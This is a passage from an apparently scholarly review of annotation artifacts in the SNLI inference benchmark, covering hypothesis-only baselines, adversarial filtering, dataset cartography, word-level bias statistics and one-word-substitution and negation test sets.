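The full score is a weighted mean of the other two, with the sizes of the subsets as weights. For DIIN,

0.67 × 93.4 + 0.33 × 72.7 ≈ 86.6

which matches the reported 86.5 apart from rounding. DIIN's published score is 88.0, but 86.5 is the right figure to compare with 72.7 because it comes from the same trained copy.

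None of these models reaches 90 percent on the full test set. Liu, Zheng and colleagues later ran newer models on the same Hard subset:

| Model | Full test set (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 84.5 | 69.3 |
| DAM | 85.8 | 72.0 |
| ESIM | 87.6 | 75.2 |
| BERT | 90.5 | 80.3 |
| XLNet | 90.9 | 80.7 |
| RoBERTa | 91.7 | 82.7 |

In *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021) averaged BERT's accuracy over 25 training runs and got nearly the same result, 89.8 percent on the full test and 79.4 percent on the Hard subset.

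Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 SNLI pairs. The model scored 92.5 percent on the full test and 68.0 percent on the items that Cosma and colleagues had classed as hard in 2024. Gururangan's Hard subset is a different set, made up of the items that fastText got wrong, so the 68.0 does not mean that GPT-4o-mini is worse than RoBERTa on that subset.

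Under the weighted mean, even a model with a perfect Easy score needs about 70 percent on the Hard subset to reach 90 overall. A model above 90 percent therefore cannot be relying on the hypothesis alone, unless it extracts far more information from hypotheses than any classifier in these studies. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) report that RoBERTa gets only about 70 percent without the premise. That is one point more than InferSent got without the premise in 2018, although RoBERTa beats InferSent by seven points when both sentences are given. Pretraining has hardly helped models guess from the hypothesis, so most of the progress since 2018 must come from better use of the premise.

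### What the gap shows

Gururangan and colleagues found that most of the models' correct answers came from Easy items, and concluded that models "rely heavily on annotation artifacts in the hypothesis". This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Easy items make up 67 percent of the test set. A model equally accurate on Easy and Hard items would get 67 percent of its correct answers from Easy items, and DIIN got about 72 percent.

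The gap between DIIN's scores of 93.4 on Easy items and 72.7 on Hard ones is better evidence, but it has several possible causes. DIIN may follow clues in the hypothesis, which help on Easy items and mislead on many Hard ones. Easy items may also be easier inferences. If the premise shows a man surfing, "The man is sleeping" is an obvious contradiction to anyone who reads both sentences, and it also contains a give-away word. Gururangan and colleagues acknowledge that Easy items include real inferences, such as from "dog" to "animal".

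Doubtful labels probably widen the gap as well. When a hypothesis has all the marks of a contradiction but its gold label is entailment, the label is sometimes wrong. Liu, Zheng and colleagues illustrate hard items with a premise about a bare-chested man fitting his head and arm into a toilet seat. The hypothesis is "A gentleman with no chest hair, wrangles his way through a toilet seat", and the gold label is entailment. But "bare-chested" only means that he has no shirt on, so he may still have chest hair. A model that answers "neutral" is arguably more accurate than the people who voted on the label. Gururangan and colleagues give no human score for the Hard subset, so it is hard to say how large the gap would be for a competent reader.

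Whatever DIIN does with the premise, its score of 72.7 percent on these items is good. Guessing would get about a third of them right, and fastText by definition got none.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues built a stricter test from their list of word patterns. In their own hard set, every listed pattern in the hypothesis points to a wrong label, and in their easy set every one points to the right label. RoBERTa scored 98.9 percent on the easy set and 75.8 on the hard set, and InferSent scored 97.2 and 58.9. A model that only followed the patterns would get almost nothing right on the hard set. The patterns probably influence the models' answers, RoBERTa's less than InferSent's, but they don't usually determine them.

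Tsuchiya tested two LSTM models more directly. After training them on complete pairs, he replaced every word of the test premises with the symbol for an unknown word. On the items that Naive Bayes had labeled correctly, one model still scored 66.0 percent and the other 56.7, compared with about 37 for always giving the most common label. Tsuchiya concluded that on such items the networks predict labels from the hypothesis and do not recognize entailment. The experiment does show that the models learned the clues even though they were trained with the premises. But with the premises restored, the two models scored 87.8 and 90.1 percent on the same items. Their use of the clues without the premise doesn't settle how they choose labels when they have it.

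*Auditing Failure Attribution*, a 2026 paper on models that judge why AI agents failed, notes that a successful test with part of the input missing "shows that a cue exists, not that models use it". To check whether a model relies on the cue, researchers usually test it on new examples in which the cue no longer predicts the label, or on examples from writers who did not contribute to the training data.

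### Shortcuts that need both sentences

A dataset can also pass the hypothesis-only test and still be easy to cheat on. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, demonstrated this with altered versions of SNLI. In one, they added a code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, and the two together determined the label:

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
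|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C in premise | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E in premise | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each row and each column contains every label once, so neither code word alone gives any information about the label. A model given both can score 100 percent without understanding any English.

The real SNLI has similar but less perfect shortcuts. Feng and colleagues gave a BERT-based hypothesis-only model the last noun of the premise as well. Its accuracy rose from 70.1 to 74.6 percent, so it solved about 15 percent of the items that the hypothesis-only version had got wrong. In one of them, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the added noun is "camera". The hypothesis-only model answered entailment, but the model with the noun correctly answered contradiction, probably because children in SNLI's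 captions often smile at cameras. A person might make the same guess from knowing what photographs usually show, but the word "camera" doesn't imply that anybody is smiling.

Word overlap is another such shortcut. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8 percent of entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2 percent of neutral and contradictory ones. A model that answers "entailment" whenever this happens will be right in about 96 percent of those cases, including some Hard items, without considering how the words fit together.

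A dataset can contain shortcuts even if a hypothesis-only model fails on it. On SICK, the hypothesis-only models of Tsuchiya and of Poliak and colleagues did no better than always guessing the most common label. But Alice Lai and Julia Hockenmaier had shown in 2014 that simple features, including negation and word overlap, predict SICK's labels well.

Researchers still use the hypothesis-only test to vet new datasets. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which tests knowledge of Southeast Asian cultures, reports hypothesis-only scores between 21 and 29 percent, below the 33.3 percent expected from guessing. It concludes that the data requires reasoning over both sentences. That conclusion doesn't follow, for the reason Feng and colleagues give. The low scores are evidence only against clues that the tested models could have found in the hypothesis.

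A good Hard score also doesn't rule out shortcuts that need both sentences. RoBERTa's 82.7 percent shows that it uses the premise, but not how it uses it.

### Changing the premise

Srikanth and Rudinger tested whether a model follows the clues or the premise. They took SNLI test pairs that either a hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a bag-of-words model had labeled correctly, so most of the hypotheses probably contained clues. They then rewrote the premise to change the correct label, but kept the hypothesis. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicted a premise about a girl walking an ox in a green field. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, and the label becomes entailment. If a model relies only on the hypothesis, its answer should stay the same and be wrong.

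One of the two researchers edited 300 pairs, 50 for each possible change of label. The other labeled them without seeing either the old label or the intended one. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect. An ordinary RoBERTa, trained on complete SNLI pairs, had these accuracies on the edited pairs:

| Original label | New label: entailment | New label: neutral | New label: contradiction |
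|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

The average is 73 percent. The bag-of-words model, which also saw both sentences, got 16 percent. Part of that failure comes from how Srikanth and Rudinger chose the pairs, which included some this model had got right under the old label. The low score still suggests that RoBERTa was doing more than adding up separate words and phrases.

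Srikanth and Rudinger write that RoBERTa's accuracy was consistently above 70 percent, but it was right on only 42 percent of pairs that changed from neutral to entailment. With 50 such pairs, the margin of error is about 14 points, so its true accuracy on them is still probably well below its accuracy on the other groups. RoBERTa may have kept predicting neutral because of clues such as an added reason or detail. Or these pairs may be harder, because a premise that entails a detailed hypothesis has to support every detail. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

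RoBERTa's average of 73 percent is also well below its 91 percent on the ordinary test set. So the paper's title is right that the model doesn't ignore the premise, but the clues may still lead it to some wrong answers. Srikanth and Rudinger say that using the premise is necessary for inference, but they don't say that it is sufficient.

This is the best evidence here on the method claim, that a model reaches its answers by working out how the two sentences are related. It rules out the simplest alternative, that RoBERTa predicts the label mostly from the hypothesis.

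### When language models write the hypotheses

If the clues come from tired or hurried workers, a language model might write cleaner data. Proebsting and Poliak tested this by giving several models the instructions that SNLI's workers had received. They kept the output of GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral but dropped PaLM 2's, because they agreed with only 77 percent of its labels in a check of 300 pairs.

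They first published the results as *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024). For each dataset, they trained BERT on the hypotheses alone and tested it on hypotheses from all four:

| Training hypotheses | Tested on SNLI (%) | Llama-2 (%) | Mistral (%) | GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 72 | 70 | 65 | 88 |
| Llama-2 | 58 | 91 | 70 | 81 |
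| Mistral | 51 | 77 | 86 | 72 |
| GPT-4 | 65 | 73 | 68 | 96 |

The machine-written hypotheses reveal their labels without the premise much more often than the human-written ones do. GPT-4's do so most often, although its labels were the most accurate. Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3 percent of them, compared with 92.7 percent for SNLI. Checking that each pair has the right label, the usual form of quality control, therefore does not detect this problem.

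The language models also repeat phrases far more than people do. "Swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, over a fifth of them. A Naive Bayes classifier that uses only the ten most informative words gets over 60 percent accuracy on each of the machine-written datasets, but on SNLI it barely beats always guessing the most common label.

Many of the patterns are familiar. Entailed hypotheses use general words such as "person" and "activity", neutral ones add intentions and relationships, and contradictions contain negations or incompatible activities. A classifier trained on SNLI's human-written hypotheses even scores higher on GPT-4's hypotheses (88 percent) than on SNLI's own (72 percent).

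Some of this probably comes from the instructions, as it did with the human workers. Several give-away words, such as "There" in GPT-4's entailments and "couch" in Mistral's contradictions, appear in the prompt's example. The models may also have seen SNLI during pretraining. Proebsting and Poliak found little word-for-word overlap with SNLI's hypotheses, but SNLI could still have influenced the models in a more general way. They wanted to include models with public training data, which would have let them check, but those models wrote poor entailments.

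These results matter for UnitedSynT5's 94.7 percent, the highest score on SNLI, because nearly half of its training pairs had machine-written hypotheses. People wrote all of SNLI's test hypotheses, so clues in the added data can raise the score only if they also work on human writing. Clues from machine-written hypotheses partly worked on human ones in Proebsting and Poliak's experiment, where the classifier trained on GPT-4's hypotheses got 65 percent on SNLI's. The clues in UnitedSynT5's extra pairs may match SNLI's even more closely, because FLAN-T5 wrote those pairs from prompts that included SNLI examples.

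## Removing predictable examples, and when a word pattern is a flaw

A hypothesis-only classifier gets 67 percent of SNLI's test pairs right, but it can find only clues in the hypothesis. Researchers have also searched the whole dataset for patterns that reveal the label, including patterns that involve both sentences. One method is to train many simple classifiers and remove the examples they predict most reliably.

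### How AFLite filters a dataset

This method is called AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced it for a set of commonsense puzzles, and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied it to SNLI. It works as follows:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on a random tenth of the training pairs, then set those pairs aside. Run all the other pairs through the network and save the vector it computes for each one just before it chooses a label.
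2. Pick 50,000 of these pairs at random and train a linear classifier on their vectors. Such a classifier only multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Use it to predict the labels of the remaining pairs.
3. Do this 64 times with different random picks. A pair's predictability score is the share of its predictions that were correct.
4. Remove the 10,000 pairs with the highest scores, but spare any that score below 0.75.
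5. Go back to step 2 with the pairs that are left, and stop when fewer than 10,000 of them reach 0.75.

Suppose a pair falls outside the training sample in 58 of the 64 rounds, and the classifiers label it correctly in 50 of those. Its score is 50/58, or 0.86, so AFLite may remove it.

The classifiers are simple, but their vectors come from RoBERTa, which has already trained on about 55,000 SNLI pairs when the filtering starts. The vectors may therefore reflect a real comparison of the two sentences. A high score shows that a pair is easy for RoBERTa, but not that a crude pattern predicts the label.

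### A fall of 30 points

Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI three times, using vectors from ESIM, BERT and RoBERTa. Each time they trained models on the filtered training set and tested them on a filtered development set:

| | Unfiltered (%) | ESIM filter (%) | BERT filter (%) | RoBERTa filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 78.9 | 71.4 | 62.6 |
| BERT | 91.3 | 74.7 | 61.8 | 57.0 |
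| ESIM (with pretrained word vectors) | 88.7 | 61.5 | 54.2 | 51.9 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 53.6 | 49.5 | 48.5 |
| People | 88.1 | 82.3 | 80.3 | 77.8 |

The RoBERTa filter left only 92,000 training pairs, but the smaller training set explains little of the fall in accuracy. RoBERTa still scored 88.3 percent when trained on 92,000 randomly chosen pairs.

The human score is the share of individual votes that match the gold label. Since a gold label needs three of the five votes, this score can't fall below 60 percent, however confusing the pairs are. Model scores have no such minimum, so the comparison somewhat favors people.

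Le Bras and colleagues conclude that ordinary benchmark scores may overstate what models can do. The fall itself is weak evidence for this, because removing pairs that a model gets right lowers its score regardless of why it got them right. As a rough estimate, if the filter kept the same share of development pairs as of training pairs (about one in six), about 1,650 were left, and RoBERTa got about 620 of them wrong, compared with about 730 on the full development set. The low score could therefore come from mostly the same mistakes, divided by a much smaller total.

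The kind of pair the filter removed matters more. In one removed pair, the premise is "A man in a green apron smiles behind a food stand" and the hypothesis is "A man smiles". A model could get this right by counting shared words, since all the hypothesis's words are in the premise, but the inference is also valid. In another removed pair, the premise describes a woman about to run on a treadmill, and the hypothesis contradicts it by saying she is about to sleep on it. "Sleep" is one of SNLI's best-known give-away words. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that their method may remove examples that are simply easy.

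Some of the pairs that remained have debatable labels. In one, the premise is "An older gentleman speaking at a podium", the hypothesis is "A man giving a speech", and the label is neutral. Many readers would label the pair entailment.

### Mapping the examples a model struggles with

Dataset cartography sorts examples by how a model's answers change during training. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on SNLI for six epochs, which are complete passes through the training data. After each epoch e they recorded the probability pₑ that the model gave to each example's gold label. Two numbers then describe example i over E epochs:

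confidence: μᵢ = (1/E) Σₑ pₑ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

variability: σᵢ = √[(1/E) Σₑ (pₑ(yᵢ | xᵢ) − μᵢ)²]

Here xᵢ is the sentence pair and yᵢ its gold label. Confidence is the mean of the probabilities and variability is their standard deviation. If the six probabilities were 0.2, 0.8, 0.4, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.7, confidence would be 0.55 and variability about 0.26.

Swayamdipta and colleagues call most SNLI pairs easy to learn, because they have high confidence and low variability. Pairs with low confidence and low variability are hard to learn, because the model consistently gives the gold label a low probability. Pairs with high variability are ambiguous to the model, though not necessarily to people.

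They then trained new models on a third of the data at a time. NLI Diagnostics, the second test in the table, has about 1,100 hand-written pairs that cover logic, word meaning and other kinds of inference.

| Training pairs | SNLI test (%) | NLI Diagnostics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 92.0 | 61.8 |
| Random third | 91.3 | 60.4 |
| Hardest-to-learn third | 91.8 | 62.0 |
| Most ambiguous third | 92.2 | 63.5 |

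These results are the best of three runs, and the 1.7-point gain on NLI Diagnostics is only about 19 items, so it may be partly luck. The SNLI column is more informative, because it shows that RoBERTa can pass 90 percent with most of the easy pairs removed from its training data. Its score therefore doesn't depend on training on those pairs.

### Wrong and disputed labels

The main objection to filtering is that models also struggle with mislabeled pairs. Among the hard-to-learn examples that Swayamdipta and colleagues print, a premise about a group of men in a blue car is labeled as entailing "One woman is driving the blue car". Another premise, about pedestrians walking down a street, is labeled as contradicting "The pedestrians are outside".

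To find more such errors, they deliberately gave some examples wrong labels, retrained the model and used its confidence scores to build an error detector. The detector flagged about 15,000 SNLI training pairs. Two of the researchers relabeled 50 flagged and 50 unflagged pairs without seeing the original labels. They judged 76 percent of the flagged pairs to be mislabeled or too ambiguous to label, compared with 4 percent of the unflagged pairs.

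Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, also found mislabeled pairs among SNLI's hardest, with a different measure. They fine-tuned one copy of a model normally and another on blank inputs, from which it could learn only how common each label is. A pair's difficulty depends on how much the sentences help:

PVI = log₂ p(gold label | sentences) − log₂ p(gold label | blank)

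Pointwise V-information (PVI) measures, in bits, how much the sentences in a pair raise or lower the probability a model gives the gold label. With blank input, the model gives each SNLI label a probability of about 1/3. If the sentences raise the gold label's probability to 0.9, PVI is about 1.4, and if they lower it to 0.1, PVI is about −1.7. A negative value means that the model would have predicted the gold label better without the sentences, which can happen when the label is wrong. PVI scores for SNLI pairs correlated above 0.8 between four models, so largely the same pairs are hard for each model. Ethayarajh and colleagues also found that word order has little effect on how difficult SNLI is for a model.

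Phang, Chen and colleagues found the same tendency in SNLI's development set (*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, 2021), even though at least three people chose each label in the development and test data. They ran AFLite on the development set with vectors from 18 models and looked up the five votes for each pair. On the full set, 88.1 percent of votes match the gold label, compared with 75.0 percent among the pairs left by the RoBERTa filter. Low agreement can mean a wrong label, an ambiguous pair or one that careless people get wrong, and the votes aren't enough to tell which.

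Filtering also makes models hard to compare. Phang and colleagues found that with the strongest filters, all 18 models scored between about 35 and 45 percent, close to the 33 percent expected from guessing, and their ranking changed with the choice of filter. A model usually dropped several places when the filtering used its own vectors. RoBERTa's 62.6 percent came from data filtered with its own vectors, so its 71.4 percent on the BERT filter, where people got 80.3, is a fairer figure.

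Label noise explains only part of RoBERTa's drop, though. The RoBERTa filter lowered the human score by 10 points and RoBERTa's by 30. If disputed labels lower the model's score about as much as an individual annotator's, they account for roughly a third of its drop. The rest could come from lost shortcuts, harder inferences or the filter's selection of RoBERTa's own mistakes, and AFLite can't separate these causes.

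### Should any single word predict the label?

To decide whether a predictable pair is a bad one, researchers need a rule for which patterns count as flaws. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a strict rule: in a test of language understanding, no single word should give any information about the label. In SNLI's case,

p(label | word) = 1/3

for every word and every label. They call a task that meets this condition a competency problem. Their reasoning is that meaning comes from how words combine. "Amazing" usually signals a good film review, but a competent reader also understands "not amazing" and sarcasm. A model that relies on the word alone has learned how often reviewers use it in each way.

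To test whether a word breaks the rule, they use a z-statistic:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have a given label, and p₀ is 1/3. The denominator is how much p̂ would typically vary by chance.

Take some invented counts. Suppose "umbrella" occurs 900 times, 360 of them in neutral pairs, so that p̂ is 0.40. Then

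z = (0.400 − 0.333) / √(0.333 × 0.667 / 900) ≈ 0.0667 / 0.0157 ≈ 4.2

A z of 4.2 would be very strong evidence for a single word chosen in advance. But Gardner and colleagues tested about 28,000 words, and a few of those would get high z values by chance. They therefore divided their significance level of 0.01 by 28,000, which raises the threshold for z to about 5, so the invented word doesn't qualify as an artifact. If it occurred 3,600 times with the same 40 percent share, its z would double to 8.5 and it would qualify.

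PMI would be 0.18 in both cases, but z also depends on how often the word occurs. As a real example, *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (Serrano, Dodge and Smith, 2023) reports that "nobody" appears in 2,368 contradictions in SNLI's training set and only 13 other pairs. That gives a z of about 68.

Gardner and colleagues found far more suspicious words than the earlier lists contain. The two with the highest z for neutral are "for" and "to", perhaps because workers often made a caption neutral by adding a purpose. Even a slight lean towards one label can give such a common word a large z, so a large z doesn't mean that the word helps a classifier much.

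Other researchers have used the statistic to filter new examples. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) describes a procedure that accepts an example only if none of its features is already too closely tied to its label. *FinNLI* (2025), a dataset of financial texts, applied this procedure to hypotheses written by the language model Llama. Before filtering, "influenced" had a z of 60 for neutral. Afterwards, "no" still had a z of 31 for contradiction, so the filter weakened such patterns but did not remove them all.

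### How slight habits become detectable patterns

Gardner and colleagues use a simple model with two labels to show how writing habits produce these patterns. Imagine that a worker thinks of examples from a perfectly balanced supply. Whenever a certain word turns up with the less natural label, the worker discards the idea with probability r and thinks of another. Of every two ideas containing the word, one for each label, the worker keeps on average one with the natural label and 1 − r with the other. The natural label's share is therefore

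1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

If workers discard one unnatural idea in ten, the share is 52.6 percent instead of 50. After 100 occurrences, z would typically be about 0.5, which is too small to distinguish from chance, but after 10,000 it would be about 5.3. Collecting more data in the same way makes the habit easier to detect but does not cancel it out.

Gardner and colleagues don't claim that people really write this way, but the model explains why a corpus of SNLI's size has so many suspicious words even if no one was very careless. Hiring more writers would help if their habits differed, but SNLI's workers all read the same instructions.

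Patterns in the data matter less if models don't use them, so Gardner and colleagues tested a fine-tuned ALBERT, a relative of BERT, by giving it single words as its whole input. Compared with the 50 words with the lowest z for each label, the 50 with the highest raised the label's predicted probability by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. The model had therefore learned the patterns, but, as with the hidden premises, this doesn't show how much they affect its answers to full pairs.

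However, they also found far fewer suspicious words in pairs from the ambiguous part of SNLI's cartography map than in a random sample of the same size. RoBERTa scored 92.2 percent after training on the most ambiguous third. It can apparently pass 90 percent without most of SNLI's word patterns in its training data, although it could still be using patterns in longer phrases.

### The case against balancing every word

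Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, accept that any word can mislead a model, but argue that the same is true of any phrase. Their example is a tiny set of reviews:

| Text | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | Positive |
| very bad | Negative |
| not good | Negative |
| not bad | Positive |

Each word occurs once with each label, so the set passes Gardner's test. A model can still memorize the four phrases and then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". To prevent this, the dataset's makers would have to balance the phrases too, making "very good" negative as often as positive, but then no model could learn from the set what "very good" means. If they balanced every combination of words up to the length of the longest text, the texts would give a model no information about their labels.

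Serrano and colleagues gave some SNLI training pairs more weight than others to balance 3,866 words across labels at once. The average imbalance for those words fell from 0.057 to 0.040, but for a sample of two-word sequences it rose from 0.059 to 0.122. RoBERTa, trained on the reweighted data, was still more accurate on pairs where a word had its usual label than on pairs where it didn't. Shortcuts may not explain the whole gap, since pairs with unusual labels may also be of lower quality.

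Schwartz and Stanovsky's second objection is that some patterns are worth learning. People leave much of what they mean unsaid, and readers fill the gaps with default assumptions, for example that someone who receives a gift is happy. A dataset in which gifts made people unhappy half the time would teach a model to drop a useful assumption.

This objection is stronger for film reviews than for SNLI. An SNLI label describes a relation between two sentences, so a word in one of them should rarely determine it. A model should learn that gifts usually please people, because that helps it relate a premise about a gift to a hypothesis about a smiling woman, but it doesn't need to learn that hypotheses containing "sad" tend to be neutral.

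Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, asks where word patterns come from. In his toy grammar, every review names a dish, adds a verb phrase such as "is" or "isn't", and ends with an adjective. Three things can make words predict the sentiment:

- Reviewers may like pizza more than sushi, so that "pizza" predicts praise.
- They may use "isn't" more often in one kind of review than in the other.
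- They may use "isn't" less than half the time, so that "delicious" predicts praise.

The third can arise without prejudice or carelessness. If half the reviews are positive and writers negate one sentence in ten, 90 percent of the reviews containing "delicious" will be positive. For no word to predict the label, writers would have to negate exactly half their sentences, which nobody does. Eisenstein concludes that almost any real dataset will break Gardner's rule, so breaking it can't be enough to make a pattern a flaw.

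He also suggests asking whether replacing the word would change the correct label. Changing "pizza" to "sushi" doesn't change the sentiment, so a model that relies on "pizza" has learned something it shouldn't. Changing "delicious" to "disappointing" reverses the sentiment. Researchers need to know how the task works to apply this test, and they can't learn that from word counts alone.

By this test, "sleeping" in SNLI differs from "pizza". If a premise shows a man surfing, changing "The man is sleeping" to "The man is surfing" turns a contradiction into an entailment. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) makes the same distinction and argues that words that affect the label are the more common kind in language tasks. Training a model to ignore "sleeping" would therefore be a mistake. The flaw is that a model can often guess the label from the word without seeing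 the premise.

"Favorite" is a harder case. It is strongly tied to the neutral label, but Serrano and colleagues point out that captions describe what a photograph shows and seldom mention what anybody prefers. Most hypotheses about somebody's favorite thing would be neutral even if every worker wrote carefully. A model that learns this pattern will be right about captions but will make mistakes when transferred to interviews or restaurant reviews, where people do say what their favorites are.

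## Small changes to SNLI's own sentences

Eisenstein judges a word pattern by replacing a word and checking whether the correct label changes. The same edit can test a model, whose answer should change when the correct label does and stay the same otherwise. The edited pairs keep SNLI's vocabulary and subject matter, so unfamiliar text is less likely to explain a model's failures on them than on other datasets.

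### One word replaced

In *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) took premises from SNLI's training set and made each hypothesis by replacing one word of the premise. A synonym or a broader word gives an entailment, so "A little girl is very sad" entails "A little girl is very unhappy". An opposite or another member of the same class gives a contradiction, as when a man holding a saxophone becomes a man holding an electric guitar. Every replacement word occurs in SNLI's training set, and the median one occurs in about 150 examples.

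A program made the replacements, so some hypotheses were nonsense, for example when it changed "Jordan" to "Syria" in a sentence about Michael Jordan. Glockner and colleagues filtered out unlikely word sequences and then had three workers check each remaining pair. The workers judged whether the sentences described the same event, whether the hypothesis added information, and whether it was incorrect or ungrammatical. The team labeled a pair contradiction if the sentences described different events, neutral if they described the same event but the hypothesis added information, and entailment otherwise. They used the majority answer, but dropped any pair if even one worker marked the hypothesis as incorrect or ungrammatical.

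People find these pairs easier than SNLI's. Glockner and colleagues estimate human accuracy at 94.1 percent on the new set and 87.7 percent on SNLI's test set. The models of the time found them much harder:

| Model | SNLI test (%) | New set (%) | New set, with MultiNLI added to training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7 | 51.9 | 65.8 |
| Residual encoder (stacked LSTMs, no attention) | 86.0 | 62.2 | 68.2 |
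| ESIM | 87.9 | 65.6 | 74.9 |
| KIM | 88.6 | 83.5 | – |
| WordNet rule | – | 85.8 | – |

KIM is a version of ESIM that can look up how two words are related in WordNet, a large hand-built database of English words. The WordNet rule looks up only the replaced word and its replacement. KIM beats ESIM by 18 points on the new set but by less than a point on SNLI, so knowing how words are related hardly raises accuracy on SNLI's own test set.

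The new set is lopsided, with 7,164 contradictions, 982 entailments and 47 neutral pairs. Always answering "contradiction" would score 87.4 percent, more than any model in the table. The low scores therefore come mostly from models failing to label two nearly identical sentences as a contradiction when one word made them incompatible. For this reason, Glockner and colleagues suggest using the set only as a supplement to SNLI, not as a main test.

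Accuracy varied widely with the class of word:

| Word class | Example | Pairs | DAM (%) | ESIM (%) | Residual encoder (%) | KIM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colors | red, blue | 699 | 85.0 | 96.1 | 87.0 | 98.3 |
| Numbers | five, seven | 759 | 53.5 | 75.5 | 53.1 | 93.4 |
| Drinks | lemonade, beer | 731 | 52.9 | 63.7 | 52.0 | 96.6 |
| Nationalities | Greek, Italian | 755 | 37.5 | 35.9 | 70.9 | 73.5 |
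| Countries | Mexico, Peru | 613 | 15.2 | 25.4 | 66.2 | 70.8 |
| Ordinals | fifth, 16th | 663 | 2.1 | 21.0 | 5.4 | 56.6 |
| Planets | Mars, Venus | 60 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 21.7 | 5.0 |
| Synonyms | happy, joyful | 894 | 97.5 | 99.7 | 86.1 | 92.1 |

The high scores on synonyms probably don't show that the models can recognize synonyms. DAM gets the synonyms right and the ordinals wrong, as would a model that answers "entailment" whenever two sentences share nearly all their words. HANS, a later test built from templates, is designed to detect this reliance on shared words.

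ESIM did learn some differences between words, but apparently one pair of words at a time. When its training data contained no contradiction with the old word in the premise and the new word in the hypothesis, it was right on 40.2 percent of the test pairs. With five to nine such contradictions it was right on 91.4 percent, and with a hundred or more on 98.5 percent. Color words are more common than planets in photo captions. The models also start from word vectors in which "Mexico" and "Peru" are close together because they appear in similar sentences. DAM made more mistakes when the vectors for the old and new words were closer.

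None of these models had passed 90 percent on SNLI. BERT has, and it is far more accurate on the sentences with replaced words. *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems* (2019) reports accuracy on this set of 92.2 percent for the smaller version of BERT and 94.2 percent for the larger, both trained on MultiNLI. *Several Experiments on Investigating Pretraining and Knowledge-Enhanced Models for Natural Language Inference* (2019) also found that, among models trained on SNLI, BERT does well on the set and ESIM doesn't.

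The same paper also tests BERT with the premise and hypothesis swapped. If "puppy" becomes "dog", the first sentence entails the second but not the other way round, so the swapped pair is neutral. If "happy" becomes "joyful", the entailment holds in both directions. Measured against the original labels, BERT's accuracy after the swap fell by 97 points on the one-way entailments and changed by less than a point on the synonyms. Counting shared words could not produce this result, because the count is the same in both directions. The result is good evidence that BERT relates the two sentences correctly for this narrow kind of pair.

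### Broader and narrower nouns under "not"

Negation reverses the direction of such an entailment. "Dance" entails "move", but "not move" entails "not dance". *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) introduced MoNLI (Monotonicity NLI), a test set built around this reversal. Sentences were taken from SNLI's training set, and one noun in each was replaced with a broader or narrower noun from the same set. Each replacement gives two pairs, because either sentence can serve as the premise.

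One of their sentences is "The three children are not holding plants", and replacing the noun gives "The three children are not holding flowers". All flowers are plants, so if no plant is in the children's hands, no flower is either:

¬∃x (plant(x) ∧ holding(x)) entails ¬∃x (flower(x) ∧ holding(x))

The reverse doesn't follow, because children who aren't holding flowers could be holding ferns. So the pair is an entailment when the premise has "plants" and neutral when it has "flowers". Without the "not", the two labels are swapped.

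MoNLI has 1,476 pairs without negation around the replaced noun and 1,202 pairs with it. Half of each group are entailments and half are neutral. Geiger and colleagues trained four models on SNLI and tested them on both groups:

| Model | SNLI test (%) | Without "not" (%) | With "not" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 78.9 | 64.6 | 22.9 |
| Two-way LSTM | 81.6 | 73.2 | 37.9 |
| ESIM | 87.9 | 86.6 | 39.4 |
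| BERT | 90.8 | 94.4 | 2.2 |

BERT got about 26 of the 1,202 negated pairs right. Guessing between the two possible labels would get about 600 right, so BERT wasn't guessing. It evidently identified which noun was broader and then answered as if the "not" were absent. The best model on SNLI therefore did worst on the negated pairs because it was the most reliable at identifying the broader noun.

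Only 38 of SNLI's pairs have a negation in both sentences, so BERT had few examples from which to learn the reversal. Geiger and colleagues added MultiNLI, which has about 18,000 such pairs, and the results were almost identical. However, those pairs may rarely depend on one noun being broader than another.

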